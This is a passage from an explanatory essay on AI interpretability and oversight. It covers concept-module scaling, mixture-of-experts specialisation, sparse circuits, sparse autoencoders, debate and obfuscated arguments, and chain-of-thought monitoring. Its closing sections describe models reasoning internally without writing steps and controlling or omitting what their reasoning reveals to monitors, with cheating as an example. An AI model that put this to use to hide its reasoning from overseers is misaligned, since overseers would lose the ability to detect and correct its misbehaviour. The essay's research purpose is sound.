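- *Concept loss* is the error in identifying which concepts a passage contains.
- *Independence loss* measures how much the known and discovered parts overlap.
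- *Concept contribution* is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts and not from the remainder.
- *Concept alignment* is a rating from 1 to 5, given by another language model, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its label.

All four improved with more computing power in both types of model. The researchers fitted each one to a curve

$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $e$ is the value that the metric approaches as $C$ grows. These curves accounted for 49% to 75% of the variation between models. Curves that treated the number of parameters and the amount of training data separately accounted for 62% to 94%. Larger models were better at identifying concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels.

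They then used the small models to forecast the results for Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Metric | Better if | Forecast from computation | Forecast from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

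Most of the forecasts were close. Madsen and colleagues report that independence loss turned out better than predicted, but that is true only of the forecast from computation. The other kind of curve fitted the small models better, but the measured loss was about two and a half times its forecast.

Training Steerling-8B for longer did not always make it easier to read, either. Independence loss rose sharply to about 2.7 in the last third of the main training run. The developers traced this to two of their training schedules, which had caused no such problem in small trials, so trials on small models evidently don't always reveal problems that appear at full scale. They changed the schedules in a further round of training.

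Observers should also be able to steer such a model by strengthening a concept directly, but this worked poorly at first. In a test, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how much the developers strengthened them, and the quality of the text suffered. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and quality. The developers concluded that the model needed to be trained with these interventions, and later added some to its training.

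#### What the four metrics leave out

Concept contribution includes concepts that the model discovered itself, which nobody has labelled. The figure of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that people can name the reasons behind 88% of a prediction.

A larger gap is that the module describes only the last step. It can show that the concept "chemical safety" made a word more likely, but not how the main network decided that the concept applied. The module, which is the part explained in named concepts, also makes up a smaller share of larger models. It holds about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B, and the developers expect less than 1% in models as large as today's leading ones.

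The fixed library may also explain some of the improvement. A wider network has more room to keep the same 33,000 concepts apart. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests much the same explanation for why larger models separate concepts better. But this is the easy case of superposition, in which the number of labelled features stays the same as the network grows. An ordinary network may use the extra space for new features that nobody has listed.

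Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result, since it developed the training method and the model. It also chose the metrics. These measure whether the concept module works as its designers intended, so an ordinary model without such a module could not be scored on them. The finding that larger models are more readable therefore applies to models built this way, and is not evidence that ordinary models become more readable as they grow.

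The study is relevant to Ngo's worry that systems people can understand will lose to systems that learn their own internal structure. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Adding the concept module seemed to lower performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. If this holds for much larger models, developers would give up little performance by using named concepts at the last step. They still would not know how much performance they would give up by making the rest of the network readable too.

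## Networks made of specialised or sparsely connected components

Guide Labs made only the last step of its model readable by design. Developers can also restructure the main network, either by dividing it into specialised sub-networks or by removing most of its connections. Many already divide it, using a design called a mixture of experts, because this saves computation. A mixture of experts uses only a few of its sub-networks at a time, while an ordinary, or "dense", network uses all its weights on every input.

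If people could name what each expert does, developers would get some of the transparency Drexler hoped for without extra work. Ngo doubted that systems that learn their own internal structure would be that transparent.

### How a router chooses experts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture of experts, a layer has many small blocks of units (the experts) and a router that chooses among them. If the list of numbers $x$ represents the current token, the router gives expert $i$ a score $h_i = r_i\cdot x$, where $r_i$ is a list of learned weights. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1,

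$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

and keeps only the $k$ experts with the largest shares. Those experts process $x$, and the layer outputs the sum of their results, each multiplied by its share.

Suppose a layer has four experts, whose scores for the word "pump" are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If $k$ is 2, only the first two experts process the word. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, activates 8 of the 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token.

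Routing might reduce superposition because features in different experts cannot interfere with each other. Like sorting components into groups, it leaves far fewer pairs that can affect each other.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this on tiny networks that had to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. One network was dense, and the others divided the 20 numbers among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per number, and networks with more experts stored fewer. The total size stayed the same, so in this case splitting the network made its components cleaner. The dense network always reconstructed the features most accurately, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

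The way they measured superposition may exaggerate the decline. Their formula is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|^2}{m}$$

where the last fraction is roughly the number of features that expert $e$ stores in each of its $m$ numbers. If $p_e$ is the probability that the router chooses expert $e$, these probabilities add up to $k$, and the formula gives an ordinary average. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe $p_e$ as the expert's average routing weight, and those weights add up to 1. In that case, dividing by $k$ would cut the figure for the network with 20 experts to a fifth, because five of them are active at once, even if each expert stored as many features as before.

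They also show that enough experts could eliminate superposition, at least in a simple network where only a few features are ever active together. Each possible combination of active features would get its own expert. With 100 features, five active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts, too many for anyone to read.

### What one expert does

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared the units inside experts with those in dense networks, using 12 language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of computer code. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activity of 1 to 64 units. If a classifier that uses one unit does almost as well as one that uses 64, a single unit is probably dedicated to that concept.

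One unit was often nearly enough in the experts, but usually not in the dense networks. The most useful comparison is between OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many weights in total. The dense model uses seven times as many weights on each token, yet its units were more mixed. Units were also cleaner in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, had cleaner units than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

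The test gives mixtures of experts some advantages, however. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, so OLMoE had 1,024 chances to do well on each concept, whereas a dense model had one chance per layer. Qwen3 also had far more chances than Mixtral. The classifiers for an expert used only the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. An observer would still have to explain that sorting.

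Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. A language model read the 20 passages in which an expert had contributed most and wrote a one-sentence label for it, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, or completing chemical names that end in "-amine". A second model used the label to sort ten passages in which the expert had been active from ten in which it had not. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "active" verdicts that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of active passages found):

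$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most labels scored above 0.8.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that an expert typically handles many unrelated topics. One expert responded both to C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and used a second network to break each model's activity into separate features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and counted how many of about 50 clusters of meaning they fell into. The average was 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. An expert with a single topic would score 1, and 20 random features would score about 16.6.

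Requiring a score of exactly 1 is strict, since a broad topic such as medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters, but 11 is a lot for one coherent role. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) also concludes that developers should not expect a router's measure of similarity to match people's unless they train it to.

Lasy and colleagues also wrote an explanation of each expert using 45 features, and another language model used the explanations to predict when each expert would be active.

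| Mean F1 score | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Explanation from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These scores are far below 0.8, but the test was harder. Only 15% of the passages were active, so a model that always answered "active" would score 0.26. The same model would score 0.67 on Herbst and colleagues' test, where half the passages were active. Their active passages were also ones in which the expert had contributed most.

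The two results are therefore compatible. A short label can describe what an expert does when it contributes most and still miss much of what the router sends it. Predicting all of an expert's work requires a longer explanation, and even one drawn from 45 features predicts it only moderately well.

Making an expert's units cleaner may make its topics less coherent. Features in the same expert interfere least if they rarely occur together, as with C++ and cinnamon. Lasy and colleagues argue that training therefore favours putting unrelated topics in one expert. The penalties that developers use to spread work evenly across experts may have the same effect. If a batch of training text covers only a few topics, using all the experts equally means dividing each topic among many of them.

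### From the experts to the whole network

Even if researchers had a perfect description of every expert in OLMoE, a token could still take about $10^{154}$ different routes through the model's 16 layers, because the router can choose 8 of 64 experts in about 4.4 billion ways in each layer.

That figure overstates the difficulty. Most of those routes never occur, and experts in the same layer do not take each other's outputs as input. The layer adds their outputs together, so an observer who understood each expert could work out what any eight of them contribute together. It is harder to follow the sum into the next layer, where it affects both what the experts do and which ones the router selects. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets of experts, or routes through several layers, might have clearer meanings than single experts.

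The router is the simplest part of the network, since it only computes a weighted sum for each expert. Anyone can calculate its choice exactly from $x$, but people lack a description of $x$ in terms they understand, which is the same problem they have with a dense network.

An observer may at least be able to start with the few experts that a model uses most. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed three models on exam questions from nine subject areas. In each layer, a group of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every subject, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. These experts seemed to handle grammar and the framing of questions, while specialist terms were scattered among the others.

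This may partly reflect how they measured it. By default they recorded the router's choice at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, though they also report supplementary evidence from ordinary web text. When they disabled the busy experts in one layer at a time, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight. But in over a third of cases the model gave no answer, which suggests general damage, and they did not disable other experts for comparison.

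If the finding holds, it has a drawback for observers. The experts that matter most are the ones with the least specialised roles.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

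The researchers measured readability with 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activity. They measured the size of this circuit by counting the nonzero weights connecting its units. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

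The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

Understanding a circuit also allowed Gao and colleagues to predict mistakes. One model counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, which its accuracy on short lists would not have revealed. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

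The effect of growth on such a network depends on what stays fixed. When Gao and colleagues removed more weights from a network without changing its size, the circuits shrank but the model became worse at predicting code. When they made the network larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, the circuits shrank and the model improved.

For example, 10,000 nonzero weights between two layers of 1,000 units give each unit an average of ten connections to the other layer. With 2,000 units in each layer, the same number of weights gives each unit five. The larger network has more components, but each has fewer connections to trace. This matches the illustrative cost model, in which a finely split network stays easy to understand as long as each component connects to few others.

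They also tested whether a circuit still worked if each unit could only be on or off, which would make the circuit easier to describe. In noisy results, circuits tended to do better on this test too as the total size grew, but worse as more weights were removed.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match leading models. Even at this scale, they needed about a day's work to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen those three because the circuits looked simple.

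#### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit is only useful if the full model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then used the same search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 units that got over 95% right, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten units.

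In another test, the model read sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to continue with "him", to match the first name. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits it found did that, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it must have used a different method.

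Drori blames the search, not sparse training. He also set the unused units to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight he thinks they may be less faithful. His result is a warning about using circuit size as a measure of understanding, because a search that rewards small circuits can find ones that are simpler than the model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time without choosing tasks, had a language model write a rule for when the weight's absence mattered, and tested the rule on new text. In a sparse model, 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same design. The figure for one of OpenAI's sparse models was 15%. Removing connections therefore makes the remaining ones much easier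 to describe, but most still have no short description that works.

### Training a network to form modules

Developers can also encourage a network to divide itself into modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a way to do this for networks that learn by trial and error. Each unit has a position in space, and training penalises long connections. In its simplest form, the penalty is

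$$\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting them. A network can reduce this penalty by placing units that work together near each other.

The researchers trained such networks to move around small grid worlds, and used an algorithm to find modules, which are groups of units with many internal connections and few external ones. Separate modules appeared for navigating along different axes. The researchers checked what each module did by altering its weights and observing how the network's behaviour changed.

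This is a better test than showing that groups exist. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported training methods that make networks easier to divide into clusters with little loss of accuracy, but it only expressed a hope that this would make them more interpretable. A grid world is a favourable case, though, because its axes suggest an obvious way to divide the work, whereas writing a safety report has no equivalent.

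### Components that the observer adds

Researchers can also leave a network as it is and describe it with components of their own. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Lasy and colleagues used. It learns a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_F$, usually many more than the layer has units, and approximates the layer's activity $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_Fd_F$$

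where $b$ is a constant and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ are above zero for any one token. A common version learns by minimising

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first part penalises inaccuracy and the second discourages using many entries at once. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the text that activates it. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues used dictionaries of 32,768 entries, with 32 active at a time.

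The observer now chooses the number of components, and changing it does not change the network. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for these dictionaries, found that larger ones generally reconstruct the activity better and have entries that are easier to interpret individually. But they can be worse at giving each concept its own entry.

One reason is that entries can split as a dictionary grows. A small dictionary may have a single entry for maths, while a larger one has separate entries for geometry and topology and none for maths as a whole. The training objective can favour splitting even when it serves no purpose. In an artificial case Shi and colleagues describe, 1,000 random entries scored better on that objective than the best possible dictionary of two.

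Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as $s + w$, where $s$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for "starts with S" and the word itself. A dictionary with entries for $s$ and $w$ must use both, at a total strength of 2. A dictionary with an entry along $s + w$ can reconstruct the word equally well using that entry alone, at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The penalty is lower, so training favours the second dictionary. The entry for "starts with S" then does not activate on "short", and anyone who uses it to find words starting with S will miss some.

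Researchers measure absorption by counting how often this happens. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with ten words that begin with S: if the main entry misses three of them and other entries cover those three, the absorption is 30%. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35% in one comparison, with more absorption in larger dictionaries and in those that use fewer entries at a time.

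Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how a dictionary with too few entries mixes features that tend to occur together. Designs that arrange features in a hierarchy can reduce the trade-off. According to *HiPACE* (2026), the strongest *SAEBench* results at moderate sparsity came from Matryoshka dictionaries, in which small dictionaries sit inside larger ones.

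Some researchers have found that an intermediate dictionary size works best. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the layer they described, in a network that outlines structures in medical images. The smallest dictionary had broad, vague entries, while the largest had fragmented ones and many that never became active. The middle size gave the best balance, although testing only three sizes can locate the optimum only roughly.

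No dictionary size guarantees that the entries match the features a network uses. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained dictionaries 200 times on artificial data made from a known list of features. The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full list.

### Choosing the size by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a principled way to choose a dictionary: prefer the one that gives the shortest accurate description. Suppose an observer wants to write down a layer's activity for $T$ tokens. For each token, they must name the $s$ active entries, which takes about $\log_2 F$ bits each, and give each one's strength, which takes $b$ bits. They must also write down the dictionary once, at $c$ bits per entry. The total is

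$$T\,s\,(\log_2 F + b) + cF$$

A larger dictionary needs fewer entries per token, which shortens the description. But each entry takes longer to name, and the dictionary itself has more entries to write down.

The following figures are invented and assume a million tokens, 8 bits per strength, 10,000 bits per dictionary entry, and equally accurate reconstruction in every case.

| Entries in dictionary | Active per token | Bits for the tokens | Bits for the dictionary | Total |
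|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40 | 560 million | 0.6 million | 561 million |
| 4,096 | 20 | 400 million | 41 million | 441 million |
| 65,536 | 15 | 360 million | 655 million | 1,015 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 28 million | 10,000 million | 10,028 million |

The last dictionary has one entry for every token, so it has just memorised the data. It looks excellent if we count only the active entries, even though having so many entries makes it very hard for a person to learn.

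The best size also depends on how much text the observer wants to explain. With 100 million tokens, the dictionary of 65,536 entries would give a shorter total than the one of 4,096, because the effort of learning it would be spread over more text. There may therefore be no single best number of components for describing a network, even on this one measure.

*Interpretability as Compression* applies the idea to handwritten digits. Entries for substantial pen strokes gave shorter descriptions than entries for tiny fragments or whole memorised digits, which matches how a person might describe a digit. Short descriptions are not always readable, so the proposal also requires that people can understand each entry separately.

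A learned dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a computation in a dense language model can be described using about as few of the model's ordinary units as sparse autoencoder features. Units have the advantage that the network computes with them, whereas an added component can predict the right output but misdescribe how the network produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew. The network reached its answer through several steps in sequence, but the added components described it as a sum of separate single steps.

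## Long chains of individually readable steps

Researchers have to trace circuits or train dictionaries to find the steps inside a network, but a language model can also write down steps in ordinary language as it works, and anyone can read these. If each step is small enough for a person to check, people might be able to trust answers they could never have worked out themselves.

### From small steps to a large answer

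Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard task by splitting it into small ones that someone can do without seeing the rest. For example, to find out how much chlorine a plant holds, one helper could list the tanks, another could read the gauge on tank 4, and another could convert the reading to tonnes. Any helper could split their task further, producing a tree of tasks. If every task splits into ten, the tree ends in 1,000 small tasks after three rounds.

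Developers could train a model on such a tree one level at a time, as the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021). A first model learns to imitate a person doing the small tasks. A second learns to imitate that person solving a larger problem by handing parts of it to the first model. Developers repeat this until a single model gives roughly the answers a huge tree of people would give.

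In process supervision, trainers score every step of a model's work, not just its final answer. Suppose a model adding up the contents of several tanks forgets one tank and counts another twice, and the two hold the same amount. The total is right, so a trainer who looked only at the total would reward both mistakes.

Both proposals rely on the argument that if every small task has the right answer, and every larger answer follows from the smaller ones beneath it, the answer at the top must be right. This is sound for any task that divides neatly, though Ngo doubted that all tasks do. But it requires every step to be right, and a checker usually knows only that nearly all the steps are right, or that the ones they have read are.

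### How small errors add up

If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, and errors occur independently, the chance that all of them are right is

$$p^n$$

If an argument has 1,000 steps and each is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that they are all right is about 0.37. The argument therefore probably contains a mistake, although any given step is almost certainly correct.

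| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An argument ten times as long needs errors to be ten times as rare to be equally trustworthy.

Real errors are often not independent, which can make it more likely that the whole chain is right. Someone who mistakes kilograms for tonnes may get ten steps wrong at once. If errors always come in groups of ten, but the average number of wrong steps stays the same, the chance that all 1,000 steps are right rises from 37% to about 90%. Some errors also make no difference to the conclusion.

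Checking a sample of the steps does little to show that the whole argument is correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a person who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. If they initially thought the argument was equally likely to have no errors or one, finding 50 correct steps should lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 50% to about 49%.

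The same sample is much more useful if the argument fails only when many steps are wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 steps are flawed, checking a sample of 50 will catch at least one flawed step about 93% of the time.

Length matters much less if a computer can check every step. The proof in the Fermat run is very long, but mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true without sampling the steps, even if none of them has followed the whole proof. A computer cannot check a safety report this way, because there is no formal language for expressing all of the report's inferences.

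### Flaws that nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to judge answers that are too complicated for people to check directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. In later versions, a debater who disagrees with an answer can pick out the part of the argument that is wrong, and the debate continues on that part alone. In the tree with 1,000 small tasks, three such choices lead to a single task, so the judge reads only the path to it.

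This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, on physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued.

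Researchers studying debate had no fix for obfuscated arguments. In these arguments, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which step is at fault. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no prime factors picks a number $X$ and claims both that there is no prime factor below $X$ and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably say which claim is false would be able to factor the number, and no known practical method can do that.

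A judge might dismiss this argument because factoring is well known to be hard. The physics arguments contained no similar clue that they were wrong. At the early branches of the tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to check every step.

Correct arguments look much the same. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions, and each had around 30 steps with less than half the tree filled in. The two sides disagreed very little at the ends of the branches, at most by about 100% against 96%, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Splitting an argument into more steps makes each step easier to read, but it can divide one large disagreement into many that are too small to judge.

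They conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or if it would still hold with a few flaws. Complexity theory gives a similar result. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, a judge with little time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With realistic debaters, the judge can essentially rely only on conclusions in MA, a class of problems whose proofs are short enough to check quickly with the help of some random choices.

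Writing out the whole argument is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable form of a computation may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the form the system itself uses is quite short. Similarly, a geologist who has seen thousands of rocks may be right to be 90% sure about a new one without being able to give a layperson an argument they could check step by step.

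### Doubt spread over many steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the second debater's task. One model, the prover, divides a question into smaller ones and answers each. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each answer is right, rather than having to find the wrong one. The prover can then challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low.

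Suppose the prover makes 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each claim a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover cannot give a more accurate probability for any particular claim without locating the flaw. These probabilities imply one expected error among the 1,000 claims, so an argument that needs all of them to be true gets little support. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without locating its flaw.

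An honest prover's correct argument could now be rated as probably wrong. If all 1,000 claims are true but nobody can easily verify them, the estimator can still give each a probability of 99.9%, which again makes the chance that they are all true 37%. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on the stability assumption that the right answer has an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly.

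An argument is stable if slightly lowering confidence in each step makes almost no difference to confidence in the conclusion. For example, if most of 1,000 independent sensor readings show a fall in pressure in a tank, the argument that the tank is leaking is stable, because lowering confidence in each reading by 0.1 percentage points makes almost no difference. A proof in which each of 1,000 steps is essential is not stable. If the right answer has a stable argument, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses.

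This is a real advance on forms of debate in which an honest side can lose just because it can't find the flaw in a long argument. But it helps with arguments that tolerate a few flaws, which Barnes and Christiano had already described as the more trustworthy kind. It does not make long, fragile arguments safe to believe, and many safety claims seem to be fragile. Showing that a chemical plant is safe, for example, requires showing that each serious hazard is under control, and one mistake may be enough to make the conclusion false.

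### Why a monitor benefits from longer reasoning

Many language models already write out their reasoning in a long series of readable steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes how models use the chain of thought to carry out calculations that need many sequential steps, which exposes some of their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor this reasoning as one safety method among several, but warn that the method may be fragile.

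A monitor is a person or another model that reads this text. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. Length affects monitoring differently from verifying an answer, because someone verifying an answer needs every step to be correct, while a monitor may need only one revealing sentence.

Suppose each passage of a dishonest model's reasoning independently has a 1% chance of revealing the dishonesty. A monitor that reads 10 passages has about a 10% chance of seeing the evidence. With 100 passages the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is 99%. False alarms can accumulate in the same way, so a fair score has to include them. The assumption of independence matters even more, because a model that never mentions the subject reveals no evidence, however many passages the monitor reads.

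OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some of them changed a model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and asked whether a monitor could find evidence in the reasoning that the hint had influenced the answer. Others asked which of several possible methods a model had used, or whether its work had a particular property. One measure in the study, $\text{g-mean}^2$, combines two kinds of success:

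$$\text{share of true cases detected}\times\text{share of other cases correctly cleared}$$

A monitor that detects 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that accuses everybody scores 0.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning was also much more informative than reading only the actions and answers. However, monitors did very badly on a test of whether models were reasoning about how to please the user.

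To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training computation varied a hundredfold. It then trained each one further on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. The researchers compared models with the same average pass rate on three tests of ability. Replacing a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer often gave much better monitorability, with a small loss of ability.

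OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". The smaller model, reasoning at length, also needs more computation than the large one reasoning briefly. For example, a model with a tenth as many weights needs about a tenth as much computation per token. If it has to write thirty times as many tokens to do equally well, it needs about three times as much computation in total.

This is some of the most direct evidence that replacing large hidden steps with small visible ones can make a system easier to understand, but it is limited. The researchers trained each model only once, the medium-sized model did not fit the trend, and they measured ability on tasks like those in training. Even if a monitor correctly predicts that a model cheated, it may not reveal how the model found the answer.

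Monitors can sometimes get more text to read by asking the model follow-up questions. They did better when researchers asked whether the model had used a hint or done something improper, especially if its original reasoning was short. They improved less when they could read only the model's reply and not its new chain of thought.

### Models that need fewer written steps

A monitor can read only the steps that a model writes down, and newer models need fewer of them. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what makes models better at solving problems without written reasoning. One factor was lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text:

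$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, so the same progress that improves a model also reduces its need to write.

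draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link, and argues that changes in design can strengthen it. According to press reports cited there, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activity through the same layers several times. Such a model can take more steps internally without writing any more of them down.

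*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models before release. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks from several fields, and is less precise. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. For Astra, it is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

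Astra did so well on many tasks that the researchers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, on which they assumed it would always fail. Without these, the estimate was 2.5 hours. When they instead dropped the tasks Astra had mastered, the estimate was about 9 minutes. The average also covers very uneven abilities. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly, compared with 63% accuracy for GPT-5.5, but its accuracy on sudoku was only 31%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5.

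Models can become harder to monitor even when they write just as much. According to OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra is much harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output, even when the monitor sees the full context. For a given model, a longer chain of thought is easier to monitor, but length is a poor guide to which of two models is easier to monitor.

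Written reasoning also becomes less reliable if a model can control what it reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models were somewhat better at this, but that control declined with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. Wang, Low and colleagues later found, however, that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Its tests did not measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

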